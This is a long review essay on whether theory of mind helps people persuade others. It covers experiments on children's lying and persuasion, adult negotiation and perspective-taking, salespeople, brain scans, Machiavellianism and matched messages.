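Autistic participants in To and colleagues' 2016 study produced fewer supporting arguments and counterarguments than their peers, according to *Persuasion and Convincingness in Adolescents*, a McGill University thesis. The thesis adds that delivery can change the impression an argument makes, even when the content is the same. So if listeners were less willing to say yes to autistic children, the cause might be the listeners' reaction to an unfamiliar manner, and not how well the children understood the listeners. Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman graded arguments by level, which avoids this problem, but a high grade need not mean that the argument would persuade a listener.

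### Teaching children about other minds

When children are assigned to training at random, those who grew up with more conversation are equally likely to land in either group, so this difference shouldn't bias the comparison. Ding and colleagues did this in 2015 with preschoolers who had been honest in a hide-and-seek game. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that after learning about theory of mind, the children began to lie to the experimenter about where a sticker was, to their own advantage. Ding and colleagues repeated the game on six consecutive days, and the trained children lied more than the control group throughout.

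The control group also lied more often as those days went on. Perhaps these children noticed that telling the truth lost them stickers, which a child can learn from rewards alone. Theory-of-mind training led children to lie sooner, but they may also be able to learn to lie without it.

Gao and colleagues then asked whether training would also lead older children to tell kind lies. They tested 115 Chinese schoolchildren with a disappointing gift. Each child ranked possible presents, including a garbage bag and a piece of crumpled paper, and later received one of the bad ones from a researcher who said she had picked it personally. She asked how the child liked it. A child who claimed to like it got one point, and another for answering her follow-up questions plausibly. The team dropped the 35 children who lied at this stage and 14 who did not complete the training or later testing, leaving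 66 children aged 9 and 10.

Thirty-two of the children were randomly assigned to four weekly lessons on stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, double bluff and jokes. A student teacher asked them what the characters thought, what one character thought about another's thoughts, and what a character could do or say to change another's mind. Answering the last question comes close to practice in planning theory of mind. The other 34 children read and discussed stories about physical events.

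| Average score | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (0 to 8), trained | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Theory of mind (0 to 8), control | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| Lying (0 to 2), trained | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Lying (0 to 2), control | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Two weeks after the lessons, 13 or 14 of the 32 trained children lied about the gift, compared with 4 of the 34 in the control group. Six months later, 6 or 7 trained children and 8 or 9 control children lied. These counts are calculated from the averages and their spread. In the trained group, lying rose and fell with theory of mind, as one would expect if theory of mind was the cause.

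It is less clear that theory of mind produced the effect. Both persuasion stories are about people who say something untrue to get what they want. In one, a girl who is tired of waiting for the swing tells her friend that the friend's mother needs her to go home. In the other, a beggar who is secretly rich claims to be too poor to buy food. Gao and colleagues removed a story about a white lie because it was too similar to the gift test, but they kept these two. The children may have learned that they can say something untrue to an adult, without learning much about how the adult would feel.

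The team's further analysis does not remove this doubt. Children whose theory of mind improved more were also more likely to lie, and the improvement explained 6.4% of the variation in lying. However, the calculation combined both groups without controlling for which group each child was in. Theory of mind rose by about 2.6 points in the trained group and fell slightly in the other, so the children who improved a lot were mostly those who had the lessons. Anything else in the lessons that encouraged lying would produce the same relation. The theory-of-mind test also used the same four kinds of story as the lessons, with different characters and objects, so some of the improvement may come from practice at the test.

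Still, it is hard to attribute the results simply to children becoming kinder. In a 2023 experiment cited by Gao and colleagues, Thiede and colleagues raised children's empathy but saw no increase in prosocial lies. This fits the Italian study of children's arguments, in which sharing other people's feelings made little difference.

Lying and persuading both involve changing what someone believes, but lying can be much easier. To lie about a sticker, a child only has to exploit one thing the experimenter doesn't know. A child who wants the last slice of cake can't do that if the friend's mother already knows that everyone was to have one slice. The child has to get the mother to want something different. The kind lie about the gift is easier still, because the giver probably hopes to hear it.

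Teaching has more in common with honest persuasion, since a teacher has to choose evidence that will change a particular person's mind. *Children's Developing Theory of Mind and Pedagogical Evidence Selection* (Bass, Gopnik and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on this with 205 preschoolers. Four-year-olds reliably chose evidence that would correct someone's false belief, but three-year-olds did not. Children with better theory of mind were better at choosing evidence, even after the researchers accounted for age and for numerical conservation, the understanding that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change how many there are.

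In the last experiment, Bass and colleagues trained children over six weeks to choose evidence for a learner, and found tentative signs that this improved the children's theory of mind. If this result holds up, practice at changing minds teaches children about minds, which explains some of the correlation between theory of mind and persuasion. Most researchers focus on the opposite causal direction. Teaching differs from persuasion, however, because a learner usually has no reason to hold on to a mistake, whereas a father who doesn't want a puppy may be attached to his belief that puppies damage furniture.

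None of these experiments trained theory of mind and then measured persuasion, though one by Ashraf and colleagues comes closer. *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes* (Fe, Gill and Prowse, 2020) mentions that it improved adolescents' negotiating skills, partly by training them to understand other people's perspectives. The programme had several components, however, so we cannot tell from its result which of them worked. A University of Queensland project, *Theory of mind and everyday social behaviour in children* (2010–2012), planned to study persuasion skills in deaf, autistic and typically developing children, and to train theory of mind in the deaf and autistic children. The training was meant to improve social skills and friendships in general. More recently, *Theory-of-mind training improves children's resistance to being lured away by strangers* (2026) used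 such training to protect children as targets of persuasion.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Gao and colleagues' lessons could be used for the training, preferably with stories in which people persuade each other honestly. Each child would then ask an adult for something. The adult would be free to refuse and would not know which lessons the child had taken. Researchers would count how many adults said yes.

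### Games with a winner

Some studies of children count successes, though usually in games. *Now we know why it's so hard to deceive children* (Blakey, 2014), an article for The Conversation, describes two games that Sher, Koenig and Rustichini played with adults and with children aged 3 to 8. In the first, the child and the experimenter each chose between one and five stickers. Whoever chose fewer kept all the stickers, and if they chose the same number, nobody got any. Most children under four could not resist taking five, which can never win. By seven, children chose one or two, as adults did.

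This game requires a player to think about what the other will choose, but it involves no persuasion, because neither player tries to change the other's mind. In the second game, which is closer to persuasion, a sender points to one of two boxes, and a receiver then guesses which box contains a sweet. If the guess is right, the receiver gets the sweet, and otherwise the sender keeps it. Children over seven mostly pointed to the empty box but occasionally to the one with the sweet, so that the experimenter could not win by always opening the other box.

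Telling the truth occasionally helps the sender against a receiver who has worked out how often the sender lies. If the sender lies with probability *p*, this receiver will open whichever box is more likely to hold the sweet, and the sender will keep it with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). A sender who lies 90% of the time keeps only one sweet in ten, and the best strategy is to lie half the time and keep half the sweets. Against a receiver who believes everything, a sender who always lies keeps every sweet. The best rate of lying therefore depends on how trusting the receiver is, so the older children may well have been thinking about what the experimenter expected. They may also have changed tactics whenever they lost a sweet, which does not require thinking about the experimenter's expectations.

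Sher and colleagues inferred the ability behind such play, which they call "strategic theory of mind", from how the children played. They also found that children with better working memory were more likely to use sophisticated strategies in the sticker game. Blakey suggests that young children may do badly because they cannot suppress the urge to grab a sticker or point at the sweet. Executive function could therefore explain some of the improvement with age.

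Some evidence suggests that competition itself makes it harder for children to use theory of mind. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021), in *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults*, found that young preschoolers were better at planting a false belief when cooperating than when competing. A child who fails at a competitive game may therefore understand more about other minds than we would infer from the score. This matters for persuasion, which is often partly cooperative, as when a child tries to talk a brother into eating his vegetables.

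Studies of lying have more often tested theory of mind separately. Gao and colleagues cite two 2021 meta-analyses, by Lee and Imuta and by Sai and colleagues, which both found that children with better theory of mind lie more. The effects were small, and Lee and Imuta found them about the same size for selfish and kind lies. Most of the studies were correlational, so pooling them estimates the relation more precisely but doesn't show what causes it.

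Fe, Gill and Prowse knew of no earlier study that used theory-of-mind tests to predict how children play competitive games. They tested more than 700 children aged 5 to 12 at five Spanish schools, and measured theory of mind separately from cognitive ability, which includes logical reasoning. The two were only weakly correlated, so the theory-of-mind tests were not just measuring intelligence.

Their competitive game was designed to reveal how many steps ahead a child thinks. Economists call a player who ignores the opponent's reasoning "level 0". A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Children with better theory of mind were more likely to play at level 1, as were older children and those with higher cognitive ability. Level 1 was also the best response to what the other children chose, so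 a child who had reasoned further would have done worse.

Fe and colleagues also told children about their opponent's cognitive ability. Older children were more likely to play at level 2 against a high-ability opponent than against a low-ability one. Few studies of persuasion vary what the persuader knows in this way, but the result shows only that children adjust their own moves to an opponent, whereas a persuader has to change what the other person does.

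In another game, a child received a gift and could respond to it. Theory of mind and age strongly predicted whether children took the giver's intentions into account, while cognitive ability had no influence. This is the clearest sign from any of the games that theory of mind has an effect separate from that of general intelligence. But working out what somebody meant by a gift is closer to the task of a recipient, who has to judge the motives behind a message, than to that of a persuader.

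*Peer persuasion strategies during rule following in 4- to 6-year-olds* (2021) was the most natural test of whether children's persuasion works, and it involved no prizes. Şen, Küntay and Kumkale asked pairs of children to follow a rule together, then recorded what each child did to stop the other from breaking it and whether the other child complied. They sorted the attempts into gentle control, negative control and non-engagement. Gentle control produced the most compliance.

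However, the study relates compliance to the children's strategies, not to their theory of mind. Gentle control may also succeed partly because of the partner. A child is more likely to be gentle with an easygoing friend, who would probably have complied anyway, and to get cross with one who has already ignored two requests. Experimenters could check this by telling children which approach to use.

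Şen and colleagues conclude that the children used their strategies flexibly. Yet children who had tried negative control or non-engagement tended to stick with it, although it mostly failed. Most of them were probably old enough to pass the false-belief task, but they skipped the persuader's last step, which is to revise the approach after a refusal. Grueneisen and colleagues (2015) point to the same problem in research on more complex reasoning about minds, where some studies have found that children can attribute mental states long before they can apply this ability with other people.

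## Experiments with adults on perspective-taking, negotiation and selling

Almost every adult can pass a false-belief task, so studies of adult persuaders rarely test whether they have a theory of mind. These studies instead examine ability, effort or accurate knowledge, which papers often treat as one thing. Ability is how well someone works out what another person thinks from the evidence available. Effort is how hard they try to do so, whether out of habit or because an experimenter has told them to. Accurate knowledge is what they correctly believe about the other person, which they may have learned by asking.

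All three affect the persuader's estimate of what the recipient thinks, but in different ways. In the example of the boy and the cat, thinking hard about the boy will not help a persuader who has no information about him. If the persuader once saw him wash his hands after touching a dog, effort may help the persuader remember this, and ability will help the persuader see what it suggests. Asking the boy takes little effort or ability.

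Experimenters can change people's effort with a sentence of instructions, and their knowledge by letting them ask questions. They can't easily change an adult's ability, so most evidence about ability is correlational, as it is for children.

### Bargaining over a petrol station

The best-known experiments on trying to take another person's perspective are about negotiation. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) compared perspective-taking with empathy, defined as an emotional connection with the other person.

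In two of the three studies, pairs of MBA students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. However, the seller needed money for a sailing trip and a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers to run the station. A lower price plus a job for the seller would therefore suit both, but each had confidential instructions, so they had to discover this as they talked.

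In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs reached such a deal. A week later, the students filled in a questionnaire about how often they try to see things from other people's point of view. Pairs with higher scores were more likely to have made a deal, though the result was only just statistically significant. In separate analyses of each role, the buyer's score predicted a deal but the seller's did not. This makes sense, because the buyer has to find out about the trip and the job. But the questionnaire doesn't measure how accurately people understand other points of view.

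In the second study, with 76 pairs, the researchers told some buyers to focus on their own role, others to imagine what the seller was feeling, and others to imagine what the seller was thinking and the seller's "interests and purposes" in selling. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and sample sizes in the paper.

| Buyer's instruction | Pairs that made a deal | Seller's satisfaction with treatment (1 to 7) |
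|---|---|---|
| Focus on your own role | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5.0 |
| Imagine what the seller feels | 15 of 28 (54%) | 6.3 |
| Imagine what the seller thinks | 19 of 25 (76%) | 5.7 |

Imagining the seller's thoughts nearly doubled the rate of deals compared with focusing on one's own role. It is less clear that imagining the seller's thoughts works better than imagining the seller's feelings, because the difference in deal rates (76% versus 54%) was not statistically significant.

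It is also unclear how much of the effect came from perspective-taking and how much from telling the comparison group to focus on themselves. In the first study, where nobody was told to do either, 69% of pairs made a deal, which is much closer to the perspective-takers' 76% than to the comparison group's 39%. Perhaps telling people to concentrate on their own role stops them from negotiating as they normally would. Preparation time may also explain the gap between 69% and 39%, because students in the first study had their instructions a week in advance and those in the second had them only on the day.

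The wording of the instruction also matters. A buyer who has just read about the seller's "interests and purposes" has a good reason to ask why the seller is selling, and the answer could reveal the sailing trip. Galinsky and colleagues measured deals and satisfaction, but not what the buyers asked or how well they understood the sellers. The instruction may have worked by making buyers better at guessing the sellers' interests, or by prompting them to ask.

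### A bigger total or a bigger share

In the third study, 73 pairs negotiated a job offer with eight issues, each worth points. The recruiter and the candidate had different priorities on some issues. The bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, while holiday time was worth up to 1,600 to the candidate and 4,000 to the recruiter. If they met halfway on both issues, each would get 2,800 points, assuming half of each issue was worth half its points. If the candidate got the full bonus and the recruiter got their way on holidays, each would get 4,000.

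This time, the recruiters received the instructions.

| Recruiter's instruction | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Pairs with the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagine how the candidate feels | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Imagine what the candidate thinks | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Recruiters who imagined the candidate's thoughts reached deals worth more combined points than those who considered only their own role. Galinsky and colleagues also conclude that perspective-takers won more points for themselves, which would be closer to evidence of persuasion, but their statistics support this only weakly. They compared recruiters' points while holding candidates' points constant. Recruiters can then gain more only if the total is larger, so this test largely repeats the finding about totals.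 Without that adjustment, perspective-takers scored 705 points more, a difference that could easily arise by chance because individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2,300.

These experiments support the claim that telling one person to think about the other helps the two find a deal that suits both, when their interests are partly compatible and they can talk freely. Persuasion is often harder, because the recipient may have good reason to refuse.

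In more competitive settings, perspective-taking can mislead people. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) cites a series of negotiations in which people who adopted an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. That expectation may lead them to act selfishly first. But perspective-taking can also help, as Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) found that negotiators who considered their opponent's alternatives were less swayed by the opponent's first offer.

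*When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* (Gilin, Maddux and colleagues, 2013) reports four follow-ups to the original studies, testing whether the choice between perspective-taking and empathy should depend on whether a task calls for cognitive or emotional skills. In one of them, people had to tell generous partners from selfish ones by their appeals. Perspective-takers did better than empathisers when the appeals were cognitive. However, Eyal and colleagues point out that the partners did not exist and that the right answers were the researchers' own judgements of the appeals. The result shows that perspective-takers agreed with the researchers more often, but not that they understood real people better.

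Galinsky and colleagues open their paper with an example of getting inside an opponent's head from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its nuclear weapons, which would let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, say he had saved Cuba. The proposal came from an adviser, Tommy Thompson, who had lived with Khrushchev and knew his interests well. Kennedy's advantage in this story was accurate knowledge, which he would not have gained from an instruction to imagine Khrushchev's point of view.

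### Imagining an answer or asking for it

Eyal and colleagues directly tested whether trying to take another person's perspective makes people better at judging what that person thinks or feels. They first described some of their experiments to 336 people and asked for predictions. About 68% expected that it would.

In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in a photograph of a face or posture, looked at a picture of someone's eyes and chose a word for what that person was thinking, distinguished real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone was lying. Some participants were told to adopt the stranger's perspective, and others received no special instructions. Those told to adopt the stranger's perspective reported trying harder to do so, but they were slightly less accurate.

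One explanation is that a photograph of a stranger offers little to think about. In the next nine experiments, participants made judgements about people they knew or had learned something about, such as which activities a partner would enjoy. Perspective-taking still did not help. Across all 25 experiments, its average effect on accuracy was −0.23 standard deviations, which puts the average perspective-taker at about the 41st percentile of the comparison group. The effect was statistically reliable overall but appeared in few of the individual experiments, so the safest conclusion is that the instruction did not help. The researchers tested several explanations for the lower accuracy, such as thinking too hard or distrusting one's intuition, but none held up.

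The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements. The partner answered in words, so the predictor still had to translate the answers into numbers.

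| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 or 7.4, depending on which half | 13.5 or 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Someone who picked numbers at random would get about three right. People who imagined their partner's day did only a little better, even though the couples had been together for an average of ten years. Their predictions were also significantly further from the answers, on average, than those of people who had no instructions. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half, because the researchers had chosen statements whose answers were unrelated. In real life, one answer often gives clues to others, so asking may help more than it did here.

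The predictors hardly noticed this difference in accuracy. People who had just heard their partner's opinions thought they got 14.8 answers right, and those who had only imagined a day in the partner's life thought they got 13.5. A persuader who guesses wrongly may therefore feel nearly as sure as one who has asked, and see no reason to ask. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, similarly concludes that getting people's perspectives directly is the most widely effective way to judge them more accurately, and that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method.

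Perspective-taking helped MBA students sell a petrol station but did not help couples predict each other's opinions. The simplest explanation is that the students could ask questions. Eyal and colleagues also suggest that perspective-taking might make people more willing to cooperate, or lead them to act on something they already know. The comparison groups in their own experiments were already trying to judge what someone thought, because that was the task, whereas a negotiator may not think about the other side at all until somebody suggests it.

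They also point out that researchers tend to study situations in which two people are known to disagree. In those situations, anyone who assumes less similarity will become more accurate, even without learning anything about the other person. For example, buyers and sellers want different prices, so a buyer who stops assuming that the seller thinks like a buyer is bound to predict the seller more accurately. Married couples, by contrast, tend to have similar tastes, and in a 1987 study by Hoch, spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own.

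None of the 25 experiments asked anyone to persuade. They show that trying to imagine another person's perspective is, on its own, a poor way to gain accurate knowledge of that person, but it might still help a persuader by making the recipient feel well treated. In the petrol station study, sellers were more satisfied when the buyer had imagined their thoughts or feelings, and a satisfied recipient may be more willing to agree. Asking people directly also has limits, though these mattered little for the couples, who had little reason to deceive each other. A seller may have reason to hide that she needs money for a trip, because saying so could get her a worse price.

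### Trying to persuade oneself

Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) studied people who argue against their own opinions. Researchers had thought that taking another person's perspective and coming up with reasons for the opposing view were both good ways to open people's minds, according to Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone’s Mind* (2019). The team combined the two tactics in three experiments with 2,734 people in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

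Participants generated arguments for a view they opposed. Those who also took the perspective of someone who held that view were less receptive to it, and changed their attitudes less, than those who only generated arguments.

The researchers attribute this to the values behind the arguments. Suppose someone supports universal health care because she cares about fairness. If she argues against it without imagining an opponent, she might write that a public system makes poor people wait longest. If she imagines a typical opponent, she might write that high taxes reduce freedom, which matters less to her. The second argument may summarize opponents' views well, but it is less likely to change her mind. In line with this explanation, the effect was weaker when people imagined an opponent who shared their values.

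In these experiments, the persuader and the recipient were the same person. The perspective-takers wrote arguments suited to an imaginary opponent, then judged those arguments by their own values. The result therefore supports the idea that a message should fit its recipient, as do some trials of message matching. It is sometimes taken as evidence that perspective-taking makes people worse at persuasion, but the experiments did not test whether an argument written from an opponent's perspective would persuade the opponent.

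These findings suggest that asking a recipient "What is the best reason you can think of for my view?" may work better than saying "Put yourself in my shoes." Medical Xpress (2019) quotes Catapano as saying that arguing for the other side without perspective-taking was "quite effective" at opening people up. But that was the control condition, so comparing it with perspective-taking cannot show whether it worked better than doing nothing, or by how much.

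### Salespeople who understand their customers

Salespeople should be good subjects for a study of persuasive ability, because they persuade for a living and their employers measure the results. In *A Sales Force–Specific Theory-of-Mind Scale*, Dietvorst, Verbeke and colleagues (2009) developed a questionnaire for salespeople and tested it in four studies. Three used statistical methods to check, among other things, whether the questions measure distinct skills and whether the scores relate as expected to other measures, including job performance. The fourth used brain scans.

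The scale has four parts: building rapport, detecting nonverbal cues, taking a bird's-eye view of the conversation, and shaping the interaction. Detecting cues is clearly part of working out what a customer thinks, but shaping the interaction is closer to persuasion. A salesperson who says she can steer a conversation is describing a selling skill, so we should expect her to sell more whether or not she understands customers' minds. The studies of children have a similar overlap between measures of theory of mind and persuasion.

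Self-reports add another problem. Chakrabarty's *Gender Differences in Salespeople* surveyed insurance salespeople by email about the same four skills, and 324 of the 9,735 people contacted (about 3%) replied. Women reported better interpersonal skills and better sales performance than men. The skills may have improved their sales, but people who think well of themselves will also rate both highly, and those who answer a survey about selling may be unusually confident in how they sell.

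*Selling Behaviors and Sales Performance* (Chakrabarty, Widing and Brown, 2014), an earlier survey of independent insurance agents, examined how theory-of-mind skills combine with selling behaviours, such as adapting a pitch to the customer. Understanding a customer cannot increase sales unless the salesperson acts on that understanding. However, one survey cannot establish whether the skills or the sales success came first. Years of successful selling may teach people to read customers, just as practice at teaching may improve children's theory of mind.

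Hall, Ahearne and Sujan avoided much of this by measuring how accurately salespeople judged what customers needed. They distinguished quick, intuitive judgements from slower, deliberate ones. Salespeople whose intuitive judgements were more accurate sold more effectively and spent less time on each sale. Salespeople performed worse when they first judged a customer's needs correctly but then reasoned their way to a wrong conclusion.

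Intuitive accuracy depended on experience in the field, similarity to the customer and empathy with them, while deliberate accuracy depended on listening skills and customer orientation. Of these studies of adults, this one comes closest to connecting accurate knowledge with successful persuasion, and the role of listening fits the finding about couples. But experienced salespeople may also sell more for other reasons, such as knowing the products better. An experiment could separate these effects by telling some salespeople what a customer needs and leaving others to find out for themselves.

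### What a brain scan can add

Brain scans seem to offer a way to avoid relying on self-reports. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby brain cells. Several regions, including the temporoparietal junction above and behind the ear, tend to be more active when people think about other minds.

Falk and colleagues (2013) studied what distinguishes a good "idea salesperson", someone who persuades others to share their preferences. They scanned people who were encountering new ideas for the first time, videotaped interviews with them about the ideas, and showed the recordings to a second group. *Getting the word out*, a companion paper about the same participants, reports that the better persuaders showed more activity in the temporoparietal junction during that first encounter. A person's intention to pass an idea on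 was associated with activity in other regions.

The scan has two advantages over a questionnaire. It doesn't depend on how persuasive people believe they are, and it took place before the interviews, so success at persuading cannot have caused the activity it measured.

Activity in the temporoparietal junction does not prove that someone is thinking about minds, because the region also responds when something unexpected draws a person's attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region is active in 80% of the moments when people think about minds and in 30% of other moments, and that both kinds of moment are equally common. When the region is active, the probability that the person is thinking about minds is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%, compared with 50% if we knew nothing about the activity. The better persuaders may instead have paid closer attention to the ideas, and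 so had more to say about them.

Even if they were thinking about minds, that may not be why they persuaded people. To test this, researchers would have to change the brain activity, for example by briefly disrupting the region with magnetic stimulation, and see whether fewer viewers were persuaded.

The viewers also watched a recording, so the speakers could not ask them anything or adapt to their reactions, a limit that better scanning would not remove. If the speakers were thinking about their audience, they were thinking about what people in general would like, as an advertiser does, and this is compatible with the rival account. Falk and colleagues also found a pattern of brain activity for ideas that spread well regardless of who communicated them, so some of the success was due to the ideas.

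*Activity in the brain's valuation and mentalizing networks is associated with propagation* (2021) reviews later research of the same kind. Successful recommenders often show more activity in brain regions used for thinking about minds, but so do recipients who are more easily persuaded to change their own recommendations. We therefore can't tell from high activity in these regions whether a person is persuasive or easily persuaded.

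The same limits apply to the brain scans in Dietvorst and colleagues' study. If salespeople who score high on the questionnaire have different brain activity, the questionnaire probably measures more than boastfulness, but that doesn't mean the difference helps them sell.

### Are manipulative people better at reading minds?

If theory of mind helps people influence others, the people most eager to manipulate others might have more of it. Psychologists have tested this by studying Machiavellianism, a personality trait that involves a cynical view of people and a willingness to use them for selfish ends.

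Paal and Bereczkei (2007), in *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism*, gave adults stories that tested their understanding of what characters thought, including what one character thought about another's thoughts. Scores had no significant relation to Machiavellianism but were associated with a tendency to cooperate. *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?* reports that Lyons, Caldwell and Shultz (2010), in *Mind-reading and manipulation*, used similar stories and found that more Machiavellian people did worse. It also lists several studies that describe Machiavellians as excellent mind-readers, so the evidence is mixed.

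Larger collections of studies now suggest a weak negative relation between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy, which means understanding what others think or feel without necessarily sharing it. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of about −0.09 across ten studies, so one trait accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. The correlation between cognitive empathy and psychopathy was −0.23. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* (2023), a literature review, counts 29 negative correlations between cognitive empathy and Machiavellianism and seven positive ones.

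Dolan (2025), in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability*, describes a recent exception, a study in which adults who reported more callousness did better on a test of interpreting social situations. Callousness is only one component of psychopathy, so this finding does not necessarily conflict with a negative result for the trait as a whole.

These correlations are evidence against the idea that manipulative people are especially good at reading minds. They are much weaker evidence that reading minds doesn't help with manipulation, because questionnaires on Machiavellianism measure how willing people are to manipulate others, not how often they succeed. If good mind-readers tend to be cooperative, as Paal and Bereczkei found, many of the people best able to manipulate others may have little wish to. The correlation between willingness to manipulate and mind-reading ability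 could then be zero or negative, even if that ability makes every attempt more likely to work.

Studies of success are therefore more useful. Bereczkei, Deak and colleagues (2013), in *Neural correlates of Machiavellian strategies in a social dilemma task*, start from the observation that Machiavellians are typically very successful at exploiting social dilemmas, despite being worse at reading minds. In a social dilemma, each player can gain by taking advantage of the others' cooperation. Someone can do well by noticing that others usually cooperate and then not cooperating in return, which requires only associative theory of mind. Taking more than one's share in a game also differs from persuading someone.

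Effort may matter here as well. *Machiavellianism and Spontaneous Mentalization* distinguishes the ability to read minds from the motivation to do so, meaning how readily people guess others' thoughts and intentions without being asked. A person of average ability who does this constantly may find more opportunities than a skilled mind-reader who seldom does.

The standard tests of theory of mind may also use settings that are too friendly. *Behind the mask of manipulation*, a dissertation on these personality traits, argues that general tests are poorly suited to studying manipulation, and introduces a test based on scenes of conflict and manipulation. The setting may matter. In two studies, Tsoi and colleagues found that adults, like young children, used theory of mind better when cooperating than when competing, even after accounting for which task they preferred and how they felt about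 deception. Someone who is good at understanding a friend in a story may therefore be much worse at understanding a buyer who is trying to hide what she would pay.

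## Trials of messages fitted to the recipient, written by people and by AI

If knowing what a particular person thinks helps to persuade them, a message based on that knowledge should work better than a good general message. Researchers can test this without measuring anyone's theory of mind, by randomly assigning people to receive one kind of message or the other and comparing the results. Psychologists use "message matching" to mean fitting a message to a known trait, value or motive of the recipient, and "personalisation" to mean doing so for one individual.

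In the studies of salespeople, those who understood their customers might also have known their products better. Random assignment avoids this problem, but the result still depends on what the comparison group reads. A matched message may persuade more effectively than one that offends the recipient's values, but no more effectively than a plain, well-argued one. Researchers therefore have to compare the matched message with the plain one to find out what a persuader gains from knowing the recipient.

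### Arguments in the other side's moral terms

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the values of people who oppose it. In surveys, American liberals put more weight than conservatives on fairness and on protecting people from harm, and less on loyalty, authority and purity. In six studies published in 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tried to exploit this difference (Stanford News, 2015).

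Participants first wrote their own arguments. Liberals tried to convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and conservatives tried to convince liberals that English should be the official language of the United States. Writers whose arguments persuaded later readers would enter a draw for $50. Research assistants noted which values each argument appealed to or attacked, and could place an argument in more than one category.

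| Writers | Appealed to their own side's values | Appealed to the readers' values | Attacked the readers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 liberals | 69 (74%) | 8 (9%) | 32 (34%) |
| 84 conservatives | 59 (70%) | 7 (8%) | 12 (14%) |

Fewer than one in ten writers appealed to their readers' values, and the liberal writers attacked those values four times as often as they appealed to them. Willer told Stanford News that moral reframing "is not intuitive to people."

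The writers knew which side they were addressing, and the prize gave them a reason to try. Perhaps they didn't know what the other side values, or they knew but couldn't turn it into an argument, like the six-year-olds in Kołodziejczyk's studies who often failed to answer an objection they had just heard. They may also have been unwilling, since someone who sees marriage as a matter of equal rights may not want to win by calling gay couples patriotic. The two writing studies cannot separate these explanations.

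Feinberg and Willer then wrote reframed arguments and tested them on readers. In the most informative trial, 261 people read one of three articles. One defended same-sex marriage on grounds of fairness, one described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans, and one was about the history of skiing. On a five-point scale, conservatives who read the patriotic article supported same-sex marriage about 0.58 points more than those who read the fairness article, and 0.52 points more than those who read about skiing. The fairness article, which made the usual argument, therefore did no better with conservatives than the skiing article. These estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with skiing runs from 0.02 to 1.02.

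Reframing also worked on liberals, who supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help disadvantaged people get ahead than after reading that the military unifies the nation. Conservatives favoured President Obama's health care law more after reading an article on how uninsured people spread disease than after reading one on fairness, though the effect on their support for universal health care was less clear.

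Feinberg and Willer fitted each article to a political group, so they needed a rule about conservatives or liberals in general, not knowledge of any particular reader. Associative theory of mind is enough to learn such a rule. For example, a campaigner may notice that conservatives respond well to the word "patriotic" without asking why.

### How much matching adds on average

In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 702 experiments on matching messages to people's goals, needs and values, with 206,482 participants in total. For example, an appeal for volunteers that mentions networking works better on people who want to build relationships, and one that mentions benefits to society works better on people with altruistic goals.

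The average correlation between receiving the matched message and being persuaded was r = 0.20. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a matched message will be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the comparison message about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if matching made no difference. Other kinds of matching, such as fitting a message to someone's age, usually have a correlation below 0.10, which corresponds to less than 56%.

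A persuader who meets a stranger should probably expect less than 61%. The effects were larger when the comparison message conflicted with the recipient's motives, which a good general message would avoid. They were also larger when the researchers had created the motive than when they had measured an existing one. Messages gained more from fitting the recipient's situation than from fitting the lasting characteristics a persuader would learn by getting to know someone.

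O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that the writer of a message faces, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The typical effect was about 0.10. They point out that if persuasiveness had a scale like that of IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, this would be a difference of three points. Matching a message to the recipient's motives would make a difference of about six points on the same scale.

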